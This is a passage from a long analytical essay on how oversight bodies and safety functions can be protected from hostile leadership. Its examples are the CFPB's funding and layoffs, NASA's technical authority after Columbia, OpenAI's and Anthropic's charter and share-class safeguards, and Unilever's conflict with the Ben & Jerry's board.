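Congress had meanwhile nearly halved the cap, from 12 per cent to 6.5 per cent, in a tax and spending law of July 2025, which limited the bureau to $466.8 million for the 2026 financial year. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* (2026) gives Vought's estimate that obeying the injunction would cost $677.5 million. Republicans passed the cut under a special Senate procedure for budget bills that needs only a simple majority, whereas a bill to abolish the bureau would normally have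 needed 60 votes to end debate. A funding formula in a statute can therefore be easier to change than the rest of the statute, even though it does not come up for renewal every year.

In July 2026 the bureau's chief financial officer told the court that the lower cap could now support its current staff indefinitely. He credited savings and employee departures. Banking Dive put the workforce at roughly 1,100, down from about 1,750 at the end of the Biden administration. The injunction could not keep employees from leaving, and the bureau lost about 650 people while the courts were blocking mass layoffs, more than the 618 whom Vought's latest plan would dismiss.

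Relocation could push out more staff. The bureau told employees based elsewhere to move to Washington or lose their jobs, although its new headquarters there had room for only about 550 people. "So this is them firing me," a financial auditor in California said in NOTUS's *Diminished But Still Alive*. Many employees thought the order was meant to get around the ban on layoffs, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB's Return-to-Office Plan Sets Stage for Resignation Wave*. The bureau has agreed to delay the relocation until Johnson is confirmed, according to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website.

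### Which duties the courts protected

The bureau's statute requires it to have a unit that handles consumer complaints, with a telephone number, a website and a database. The bureau must also research consumer markets, run an office of financial education, and have offices for military families and older people. These duties are specific enough that the courts could protect them, since a judge can tell whether a complaint line exists. Work on complaints, research and education mostly resumed in early March 2025, after the chief legal officer told employees they should be doing whatever the law required.

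The statute also requires the bureau to supervise lenders and act against those that break the law, but it sets no minimum number of examinations or investigations. Supervision and enforcement fell much further. The figures below come from the inspector general's review, except for the two total staff figures and the later enforcement staff figure, which come from Banking Dive's reports.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
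|---|---|---|
| All staff | About 1,750 at the end of the Biden administration | About 1,100 in July 2026 |
| Enforcement staff | 243 in April 2025 | 137 in spring 2026 |
| Examinations of lenders | 200 completed in 2024 | 64 planned for 2026 |
| Monitoring reviews between examinations | 559 in 2024 | None begun or resumed between the stop-work orders and January 2026 |
| Staff travel costs | About $500,000 a month until February 2025 | About $2,500 a month from March to September 2025 |
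| Complaints received | 534,700 in January 2025 | 897,000 in June 2026 |

Enforcement lawyers also dropped 18 lawsuits the bureau had filed and withdrew from another. Between the stop-work orders and January 2026, they opened two new investigations. The inspector general declined to judge whether these choices were wise, since an incoming director may legitimately prefer fewer and narrower cases. But the choices show how little of the bureau's main work the statute guaranteed. The bureau still formally existed and kept part of its working capacity, but its effect on lenders shrank sharply.

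A designer who wants more than this needs to put quantities into the rule. Congress could have required the bureau to examine every large bank at least once every two years, and a court could have enforced that as easily as the duty to run a complaint line. But a fixed number can become outdated, and an unwilling manager can meet it with brief, superficial examinations.

Minimum staffing has similar problems. The CFPB had no minimum, and in its 2026 restructuring plan it relied on the director's statutory power to "fix the number" of employees. Nuclear regulation handles this better by tying the minimum to the dangerous activity. A US power station with one running reactor must have at least two senior operators and two other operators on each shift, so a company that cuts below this number has to stop the reactor. An AI company could similarly bar large training runs whenever its safety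 team had fewer than a stated number of qualified people, which would give its leaders a reason to fill vacancies.

### Homeland Security's oversight offices

Three offices at the US Department of Homeland Security fared worse than the CFPB. One investigated civil rights complaints, another inspected conditions in immigration detention, and the third helped people who had problems with their immigration applications. Congress had required all three by statute, but on March 21, 2025, the department announced it was closing them and placed nearly all of their roughly 300 employees on leave. A spokeswoman said the offices obstructed immigration enforcement and acted as "internal adversaries".

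Advocacy groups sued in late April. The department then told Judge Ana Reyes that it had not abolished the offices and would continue to carry out their statutory duties. But it went ahead with the layoffs in May and kept the offices open with a small fraction of their former staff. The legal duties made the department withdraw its claim to have closed the offices, but they set few requirements for how many complaints the offices had to investigate or how quickly. By the time of the lawsuit, a month after the closure, the employees were already out of the building and looking for other work.

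### The council that went unpaid

The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency trains federal inspectors general, investigates complaints against them and runs a website that publishes their reports. The inspectors general's offices contribute much of its money, so the council does not depend entirely on a yearly vote in Congress. But the White House budget office has to release the money in instalments, a step called apportionment, before the council can spend it.

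In autumn 2025 the budget office, which Vought also ran, refused to release the council's money for the new financial year. The council sent staff home, and on October 1 its website went offline, along with the sites it hosted for many inspectors general. Visitors could no longer read past reports or find links for reporting fraud. A budget office spokesman called inspectors general corrupt and partisan. Two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley, pressed for the money, and the White House released part of it in November.

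Congress had exempted the CFPB from apportionment, so the same tactic would not have worked there unless the bureau's head cooperated. Congress had secured the council's source of money but left a hostile official in control of the payments. Companies can make the same mistake by guaranteeing a safety team's annual budget but requiring the chief financial officer to approve each contract.

### A board without enough members

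The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews how US counterterrorism programmes affect people's rights. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 one seat was vacant, and the president dismissed the three Democratic members, leaving one Republican. A judge ruled in May that two of the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended that ruling in the summer.

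The board's rules limited the effect of the loss. Its employees could finish projects that the full board had already approved and publish reports in their own name, as they did with a study of facial recognition at airports. But the board could not begin new investigations or issue formal recommendations. Such gaps can last for years. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 and built up a backlog of about 3,800 cases.

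One remedy is to base the quorum on the members in office instead of all seats, but a leader could then dismiss every critic and let one loyal member act for the whole board. A safer rule would let a single remaining member open investigations, demand documents and publish findings, but require a full quorum to close an investigation or approve a dangerous project, so emptying the board would block the project.

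### Rights to records and publication

A right to see records needs equally careful drafting. The Inspector General Act gave inspectors general access to "all records" of their agencies, but in 2010 the FBI began withholding some categories, such as grand jury material, from the Justice Department's inspector general. In 2015 the department's lawyers concluded that other statutes protecting those records overrode the Act in some cases. Congress restored access in December 2016 with a law stating that "all records" applied unless another statute expressly named inspectors general. The dispute lasted six years, even though the administration was not trying to abolish the office.

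The CFPB's inspector general had an easier time, partly because the Federal Reserve, which appoints and houses the office, was outside Vought's control. The bureau's chief legal officer declined an interview and Vought was unavailable, but the inspector general still obtained staffing and spending data and published the review in August 2026. If only CFPB employees had been entitled to those figures, Vought could have dismissed them or told them to stop work.

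A duty to publish also works best when the leader cannot edit the report. The Homeland Security office that helps immigration applicants must report to Congress every year, and the law forbids the department's leaders to comment on the report or change it before Congress receives it. This protects the report's content, but not the staff who gather the evidence. A company could require its safety team to publish its staff numbers, spending, unfilled posts and refused requests for information every quarter. Those figures would have exposed Superalignment's shortage of computing power months before the team closed.

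### NASA and the pressure of deadlines

Budgets can also weaken a safety function that nobody is trying to remove. On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had hit its left wing during launch. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that the shuttle programme had been under intense pressure to complete a stage of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004. Managers had received a screensaver that counted down to the date. Safety staff attended the important meetings but said little. The shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work on its own flights, so the managers responsible for the schedule also decided how much safety work to buy.

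The investigators recommended a technical authority, a group of engineers who would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. One of their models was Naval Reactors, the Navy programme described earlier.

NASA set up a first version of this system in 2005 and reorganised it the following year. Under the revised system, programme managers control the budget and schedule, while separately funded officials for engineering, safety and crew health judge whether the work meets NASA's standards. Disputes between them can go as high as NASA's administrator. NASA also created an engineering centre with its own funding to run independent tests.

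The system had a public test before the shuttle Discovery launched in July 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recorded their opposition to the launch because more foam might break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. Funding from outside the shuttle programme helped the two officials object clearly, but it gave them no veto.

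The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another fatal accident, but this is weak evidence that NASA's changes made it safer. Two of the first 113 flights had ended in disaster, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would be about two in three.

More recent evidence is mixed. In 2024 NASA brought Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its two astronauts because engineers were not confident enough in its thrusters. But in February 2026 NASA released an investigation of the flight that criticised leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware. Staff cuts had also put pressure on the technical authority. In July 2025, as roughly a fifth of NASA's civil servants were leaving, hundreds of current and former employees supported a public letter that opposed changing the technical authority for any reason other than safety. The system rests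 largely on NASA's own rules, so an administrator who disliked it could rewrite many of them.

### When the opponent takes charge

Funding from outside the annual budget protected the CFPB well while its opponents were in Congress. The protection lasted about 14 years, until one party had enough votes to lower the cap on that funding, and even then the bureau kept more than half of its maximum. NASA's separate funding followed the same principle, protecting safety work from managers with deadlines to meet.

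Once Vought ran the CFPB, the same independence helped him. Congress could not use a yearly budget to require the bureau to spend money on examinations, and he could ask the Federal Reserve for less. The defences that still worked required someone else to act. A union sued within two days, a judge enforced duties specific enough to check, and an inspector general outside his control published the figures. A safety team would seldom have a union or a statute to protect it, so the company's founders would have to give someone outside management a contractual right to enforce the team's budget and duties.

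That contract should also limit what the head of the safety function can give up. The function should be funded automatically by a fixed formula, and any reduction should need the consent of someone the chief executive did not appoint. The same person should have to agree before the head closes a major investigation or leaves a senior post vacant for more than a few months. These rules would sometimes force a competent head to keep money or staff that the work no longer needs, but that is a small drawback if the next head may have taken the job to shut the function down.

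## Writing the mission into a company's charter and share classes

A contract can give someone outside management the power to refuse a change. Founders can also write that power into the company's charter, the founding document they file with a state government. The charter overrides the company's bylaws, policies and board resolutions. A charter lock is a charter provision that ordinary managers or shareholders cannot change alone.

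OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law determines how hard their mission protections are to remove. The directors must propose an ordinary charter amendment, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares must then approve it. A chief executive can do neither alone, but can get both done quickly with the support of the board and the main investors.

### What a charter can lock

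The simplest safeguard is a purpose clause. Most charters allow a company to pursue any lawful business, but founders can specify a narrower purpose. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A hostile chief executive could claim that almost any product launch fits that description, and the clause doesn't assign anyone to challenge the claim.

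A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose, and the interests of people the company affects, alongside shareholders' returns. This protects directors who want to give up profit for safety, but does little to constrain directors who don't. In 2023 Anthropic said it wanted more than the legal status because the status lets directors put the public first, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. The status is also fairly easy to drop. Since 2020 Delaware has let a company give it up by the same majority vote as any other charter amendment, unless its charter requires a larger one.

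A charter can create a special class of shares, sometimes a single share, whose holder elects some or all of the directors. The holder need not own much of the company or receive any of its profits. Because directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, these shares give the holder a say in whether a hostile leader stays, which a purpose clause does not.

In Delaware, holders of a share class vote separately on any charter amendment that would harm the class's special rights, so other shareholders cannot outvote them. A charter can also require a larger majority for particular changes, and the company can repeal that requirement only by the same majority, a protection that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lacks.

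Delaware courts have held that a share class's right to vote on charter amendments does not automatically extend to mergers, so a board might avoid the vote by merging the company into a new one with a weaker charter. Lawyers usually prevent this by requiring the class's consent to any loss of its rights "by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

### Who can sue

In Delaware, only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of a public benefit corporation's shares can sue to enforce its duty to balance its purposes. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because the charter mentions them. Someone injured by an AI model might sue over the injury, but could not sue the directors for neglecting the mission.

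Going public therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, so a 2 per cent stake was worth about $19 billion, and only founders and very large investors could have come close to that alone. Anthropic completed its initial public offering on November 20 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, a modest pension fund or a group of wealthy critics could buy $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares.

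A successful lawsuit is still unlikely. A court will normally accept how the directors balanced the mission against financial returns if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision and made a choice that a sensible person could approve. Suppose a board releases a model after reading a report that puts the chance of serious misuse at 1 per cent. A shareholder might think that reckless, but the directors need only show that they considered the report and had a defensible reason to go ahead. Shareholders can use the same right to complain that a company is too cautious, because the directors must also weigh financial returns.

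### OpenAI's Class N shares

OpenAI's restructuring kept the original organisation as a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, but left investors owning most of the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The Foundation holds 26 per cent, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). It could not win a contested election of directors with that stake alone.

Only the Foundation holds Class N shares, which let it appoint and remove every director of the company. Investors who wanted to weaken these rights would need the directors to propose an amendment and the Foundation to consent to it. The Foundation could replace any director who tried to propose one. A later chief executive who wanted to end the nonprofit's control therefore couldn't do it by winning over the investors alone.

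OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, which is stricter than the usual balancing test. If delaying a model would cost $1 billion and slightly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could lawfully delay it or release it on schedule. OpenAI's directors may not count the $1 billion as a loss to shareholders, but they could still argue that the company needs the money to pursue its mission.

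The weakest point is the Foundation's board, which decides how to use the Class N shares and could agree to give them up. Investors could offer the Foundation tens of billions of dollars for medical research in return for ordinary shareholder elections, and its directors could sincerely conclude that the research would do more good than their votes. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who would have to refuse an offer from the company are often the people who run it. Apart from the directors, the main obstacle to giving up the shares would be the agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

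A founder could discourage such a surrender with a charter provision that passes the Class N shares to a named second body, such as a university or another charity, if the first holder gives them up. The Foundation could then step down without abolishing the role. The second body would need to agree in advance, and it might know little about AI, but investors would have much less reason to pay for the shares.

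### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave the equivalent power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the design as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Unlike most trusts, this one serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries, and its purpose matches the company's. At first the trustees could choose one of five directors, and their share was to rise to a majority as time passed and the company raised money.

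The trust reached that majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to a seven-seat board. It lost the majority in May, when Jay Kreps, one of the four directors in the trust's seats, resigned, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October (loops 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust still had the right to a majority, but the vacancy gave the deciding vote to the person it was supposed to check.

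The trustees' influence over particular decisions is also indirect. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The company must warn them before certain major steps, and they can ask for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. But Morley and colleagues note that the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. If a new chief executive decided to release a dangerous model at short notice, the trustees would have to find out, persuade their directors to intervene or replace those directors, and rely on the board to stop the release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring such a decision to go to the board.

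The public offering added more classes of shares. The table combines the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, with those in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Anthropic's shares | Main holders | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | Public investors; the founders also own some | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes while Class F exists |
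| Class E | Employees, except the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| Class F | A company owned by seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| Class N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

Class N shares carry control of the board at OpenAI, but at Anthropic they are held by investors who have almost no vote.

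### The failsafe

Anthropic wanted the trust to be reversible. In 2023 it called the trust an experiment and said that a new arrangement like this was rarely right on the first try. It therefore included a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls this a "kill switch". The required majority was set to rise as the trust gained power, because Anthropic expected to have less need to experiment and more at stake.

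The lawyers created two other ways to change the trust. The trustees and shareholders can agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, because the trustees could then have chosen directors who would approve whatever they proposed.

Outsiders long had trouble checking the failsafe. The charter that loops examined in October 2026 let Anthropic convert the trust's shares to ordinary ones only with the trust's consent, so the failsafe had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Reports put the threshold for overriding the trust at 85 per cent of shareholders' voting power. The opening summary of the October filing describes each class's powers but gives no such threshold, and refers readers to later sections for detail.

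The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is an important change from the 2023 account, which attributed that power to shareholders in general. The 85 per cent figure was reported for the older arrangement, so anyone assessing Anthropic's structure would need to check the filed charter for the vote now required.

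### What extra votes do to a failsafe

Founders who sell most of their company can keep control through shares that carry extra votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported in August 2026 that Amodei owned about 2 per cent of the company and that the other six founders had roughly equal stakes. Extra votes for the founders would have affected a failsafe set at 85 per cent.

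With one vote a share, seven founders with 2 per cent each have 14 per cent of the votes. Blocking the failsafe takes more than 15 per cent, so the other shareholders, if they all agreed, could override the trust against the founders' wishes. If the founders' shares carried ten votes each, the founders would have 140 votes for every 100 shares in the company and everyone else would have 86. That would give the founders about 62 per cent of the votes, and no one could reach the 85 per cent needed to override the trust without them.

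Giving the founders extra votes protects the trust from investors who want faster growth, and from an outsider who buys up shares to remove it. But it also makes it easier for the founders to remove the trust themselves. At one vote a share, they would need the support of about 83 per cent of the other votes to reach the threshold. At ten votes a share, they would need only about 61 per cent. The extra votes also make the founders the one group whose agreement is indispensable.

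The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve special voting shares for the founders. The result is a single Class F share that always carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote. If there are 1,000 Class A votes, the Class F share casts about 1,004, and if Anthropic sells another 500 Class A shares, that rises to about 1,506. New shares therefore cannot dilute the founders' control, whereas under a ten-vote rule they eventually would.

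The founders exercise this vote as a group, and any four of the seven can direct it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot form a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Since a majority of the continuing founders decides, two people could control the vote if only three remain.

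The founders use the Class F share to elect the three directors the trust does not elect and to decide most other shareholder votes, so the founders and the trust can each block some of the other's plans. If Mowshowitz is right about the override, the founders can break such a deadlock with the employees' help. Employees might refuse to weaken a safeguard they believe in, since many joined Anthropic because of its mission. But managers decide whom to hire and keep, and employees who own shares have a financial interest in growth. OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman when the company's directors dismissed him in 2023, so employees are an uncertain check on a popular chief executive.

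Each Anthropic founder has also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake in the company. If they do, they will have less to gain from a risky launch, but they will keep all their votes. Ordinary investors can limit a reckless founder's power by outvoting them or by selling their shares to someone who will. At Anthropic, investors can sell, but neither they nor the buyers can outvote the founders. The design protects strongly against hostile investors but much less against founders who change their minds.

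### After the founders leave

The most important date for dealing with a hostile successor is the day the Class F share lapses. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would still elect most of the board. A successor chief executive would then depend on directors whom the trustees could replace.

The rest of the board would also become harder to capture. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* relays a Reuters report that after the founders' share goes, the directors will divide into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms. An investor who bought most of the shares would have to wait for successive annual elections to replace the directors shareholders elect. Delaware law also generally prevents shareholders from removing directors with staggered terms early without cause. These protections would also make it harder to replace a bad director.

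Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. KSL reports that if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the share, the charter would still require the directors to follow its public-benefit provisions. This is a weak second defence, because the new holder could choose a majority of directors who interpreted those provisions loosely, and shareholders would have to persuade a court that the directors had gone too far.

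The trust could therefore matter more in twenty years than it does now, when the founders are still in charge. Whether it would protect safety depends on what its trustees know and care about. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. In October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Expertise in government and finance may help the trustees resist pressure from investors and politicians, but they would need others to tell them whether a claim about a model's safety was sound.

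### Conviction or corporate form

A dispute in February 2026 raised the question of whether these charter and share-class provisions matter. The US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude, the company's AI model, for "all lawful purposes", according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic insisted on two limits, one on mass domestic surveillance and one on fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the label threatened to end Anthropic's federal contracts and to force companies that worked with the government to stop working with Anthropic. OpenAI, meanwhile, accepted an agreement with the department.

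Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another statute. These interim rulings concerned what the government could do to a supplier and did not depend on Anthropic's corporate structure.

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt, in a LexBlog piece, sees the two companies' responses as a stress test of their governance. OpenAI did not visibly resist, although it had the industry's most elaborate arrangements for protecting a mission. Anthropic resisted with a thinner structure and a leader willing to risk the company's survival. Goldblatt concludes that the difference was "leadership conviction, not corporate form". On this view, structure is mainly useful for making failures visible. It cannot stop a government from coercing a company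 or an executive from acting alone, and it does not address commercial pressure that never triggers a formal check.

The comparison partly supports this conclusion. OpenAI's Foundation could have replaced the company's directors if it thought the agreement betrayed the mission, and there is no public sign that it tried. Class N shares are a weak safeguard if their holder does not want to use them. However, the directors may have believed the agreement was acceptable. The newsletter *Same Stance, Different Dance* treats the popular account, in which one company acted on principle and the other for money, as too simple.

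Conviction is also hard to identify in a single decision. If the only evidence that Amodei had more of it is that Anthropic refused, then using conviction to explain the refusal is circular. *Pathways to AGI* leaves open whether Anthropic was acting on principle, positioning itself commercially or bargaining for a compromise. The refusal was popular with consumers. Claude reached the top of the US app charts, and around 2.5 million people pledged to boycott OpenAI. Anthropic may not have expected this, but it markets itself as the careful company, so it had more to lose by giving in than OpenAI did. It also did not apply one standard everywhere, since *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* notes that its published constitution for Claude did not govern the models it supplied to the military.

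Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic cannot separate the effects of structure and leadership, because the companies differed in both. They also had different customers, staff and reputations, and the government had threatened only one of them. To isolate the effect of leadership, one would want to compare companies with similar charters and different leaders, or one company before and after a change of chief executive.

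The dates also weaken Goldblatt's inference. In February 2026 the trust's appointees were not yet a majority of Anthropic's board, and the founders did not receive their Class F share until November. The dispute therefore provides little evidence of how either lock performs. It also involved outsiders pressing leaders who wanted to keep a safeguard, whereas a charter lock is meant to restrain a leader who wants to remove one.

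Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) drew the opposite lesson, that a company's structure may shape how it balances profit, safety and national security. The two views can be reconciled. If conviction decides what happens under pressure, then who chooses the next chief executive matters a great deal, and share classes settle that question years in advance. Although a charter cannot make a leader brave, it can give the choice of leader to people who will look for courage, provided they fill their seats and are willing to use their votes.

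## Boards that appoint their own members

Even under a strong charter, someone has to choose the people who use its special powers. If shareholders choose them, hostile shareholders can replace them. If the chief executive chooses them, they will seldom oppose the chief executive. Some founders avoid both problems by letting the board fill its own vacancies. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust do this, as do many charities and private universities.

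The advantage of a board that appoints its own members is that owners cannot replace it. Suppose nine members elect their successors by majority vote. An investor who buys every share still gains no seats, and would have to persuade five sitting members to elect an ally. But the rule equally protects five members who have become careless or have misunderstood the mission. They can keep choosing people who agree with them, and nobody else can correct them.

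A mission guardian is a director or trustee with the power to put a company's mission above its investors' wishes. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that had both guardians who appoint their own successors and outside investors whose interests clashed sharply with the mission: first Ben & Jerry's, and later OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Ben & Jerry's bargain with Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company, in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign for progressive causes. By 1999 its share price was nearly 50 per cent below its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To win the sale, Unilever agreed to give the subsidiary an 11-seat board. Unilever filled two seats, one of them with the subsidiary's chief executive. The other nine went to independent Class I directors, who elected their own colleagues and successors.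 Unilever could remove a Class I director only if a majority of the Class I directors asked it to.

The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the brand's integrity. It could block the chief executive's product launches, marketing and trademark licensing if they would damage the brand. Unilever kept control of money and operations, and chose the chief executive after consulting the directors. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief for the directors' side, quotes Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's chief counsel at the time, on how permanent this was: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

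However, every employee reported to the chief executive, whom Unilever appointed, so the directors depended on that person to carry out their decisions.

For about two decades the board and Unilever kept their disputes private, although the directors sometimes considered suing. The directors say the chief executive proposed closing a Vermont factory in 2008, and Unilever dropped the plan after they objected. If so, the board was changing important decisions and had effective survival. But Unilever had not yet tried to get rid of the board, so those years are weak evidence of how well the agreement protected it.

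### The dispute over Israel

In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. A year later, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. Against the directors' wishes, the chief executive added to the announcement that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the directors issued their own statement disowning the addition. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law left little room for compromise, because a company that sold in Israel could not refuse to sell in the settlements.

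At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever shares. The directors had set out to end Zinger's licence, but in June 2022 Unilever settled his lawsuit by giving him ownership of the business, with permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted five to two to sue, with Unilever's appointees opposed. The parties settled that December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grew them. But in March 2024 an arbitrator ruled that Unilever had reasonably refused Mittal's first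 choice of recipients. That November the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking the company's statements on Gaza, and they later accused it of suppressing criticism of President Trump.

Whether the directors exceeded their authority depends on what the mission covered. Fried and Reiter argue that the governing documents listed priorities such as sustainable farming and philanthropy, described the mission as "nonpartisan", and committed Ben & Jerry's to help Unilever sell in Israel. The directors point to campaigns dating back to 1988, when an ice cream bar protested against Cold War military spending. Their best evidence is a licensing agreement that barred launches in countries with significant human rights abuses unless the board consented, which suggests that Unilever expected the board to judge some foreign policy questions.

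Unilever could block those judgements in any case. The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott* reports that a judge in a separate lawsuit found that Unilever had kept operational control over whether the boycott went ahead.

### How Magnum emptied the board

On December 6, 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum had told investors that the spin-off would not change Ben & Jerry's governance, but within ten days it introduced a nine-year limit on independent directors' service. *Ben & Jerry's changes board governance rules* (Jha, 2025) reported the limit as a measure to protect the brand's social mission. Magnum counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two other directors. It also told directors to sign its code of conduct, and the three remaining independent directors resigned instead.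 By late January 2026, six of the eight members had left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), and the two who stayed had links to Magnum or Unilever.

Magnum told VermontBiz that the changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" and with standard corporate practice (*Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*). In court, it argued that it had amended the bylaws lawfully. It also filed counterclaims alleging that Mittal abused colleagues, gave board seats to friends and channelled about $350,000 from the company's charitable foundation to a nonprofit she had founded (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

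The directors say that Magnum dismissed them but called it something else. The merger agreement let the parent company remove a director if most of the Class I directors requested it, and said that the parent "shall not otherwise remove any member". The Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief says that Magnum's chief executive called the appointment of a new director, Chris Miller, "excellent news", and that the company used retroactive bylaws to block him days later. The brief also alleges that Magnum changed the quorum so that the board could meet without any independent director, and says that the foundation's first audit in 24 years found no wrongdoing. Mittal's lawyers say that Unilever executives had earlier denounced the allegations against her as slander, and she has sued for defamation. Cohen called the changes a "blatant power grab", according to Dairy Business MEA's *Ben & Jerry's enforces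 term limits, removes three board members* (2025).

Magnum is right that nine-year limits are ordinary. Britain's corporate governance code treats service beyond nine years as a reason to doubt a director's independence. But a limit that applied only to future appointments would have met that standard without disqualifying three people at once. Proof of misconduct by Mittal would not explain why Magnum needed a rule that also disqualified two of her colleagues.

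The agreement protected directors from removal but did not clearly protect them from a new rule about who could serve. A designer can close this gap by exempting sitting members from later eligibility rules and requiring their consent to any bylaw that affects their seats or the quorum.

### The August 2026 ruling

On August 21, 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth, largely because the directors and the foundation lacked the right to sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* quotes the ruling that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively, and they do not include the right to sue".

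The directors had argued that this reading made their authority meaningless. If only Unilever or its chosen chief executive could sue for Ben & Jerry's, they said, Unilever would have to sue itself. Castel accepted that the board's powers were in tension with the limits on its right to sue, but enforced the limits. A sentence in the merger agreement letting the Class I directors sue in the company's name, at the company's expense, would have avoided the problem.

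The judge let two claims about missed payments proceed in full. The directors can also challenge the new eligibility rules, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*. Magnum stressed that the judge had not decided the merits of these claims (Mishra, 2026, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*). The legality of the term limit therefore remains undecided.

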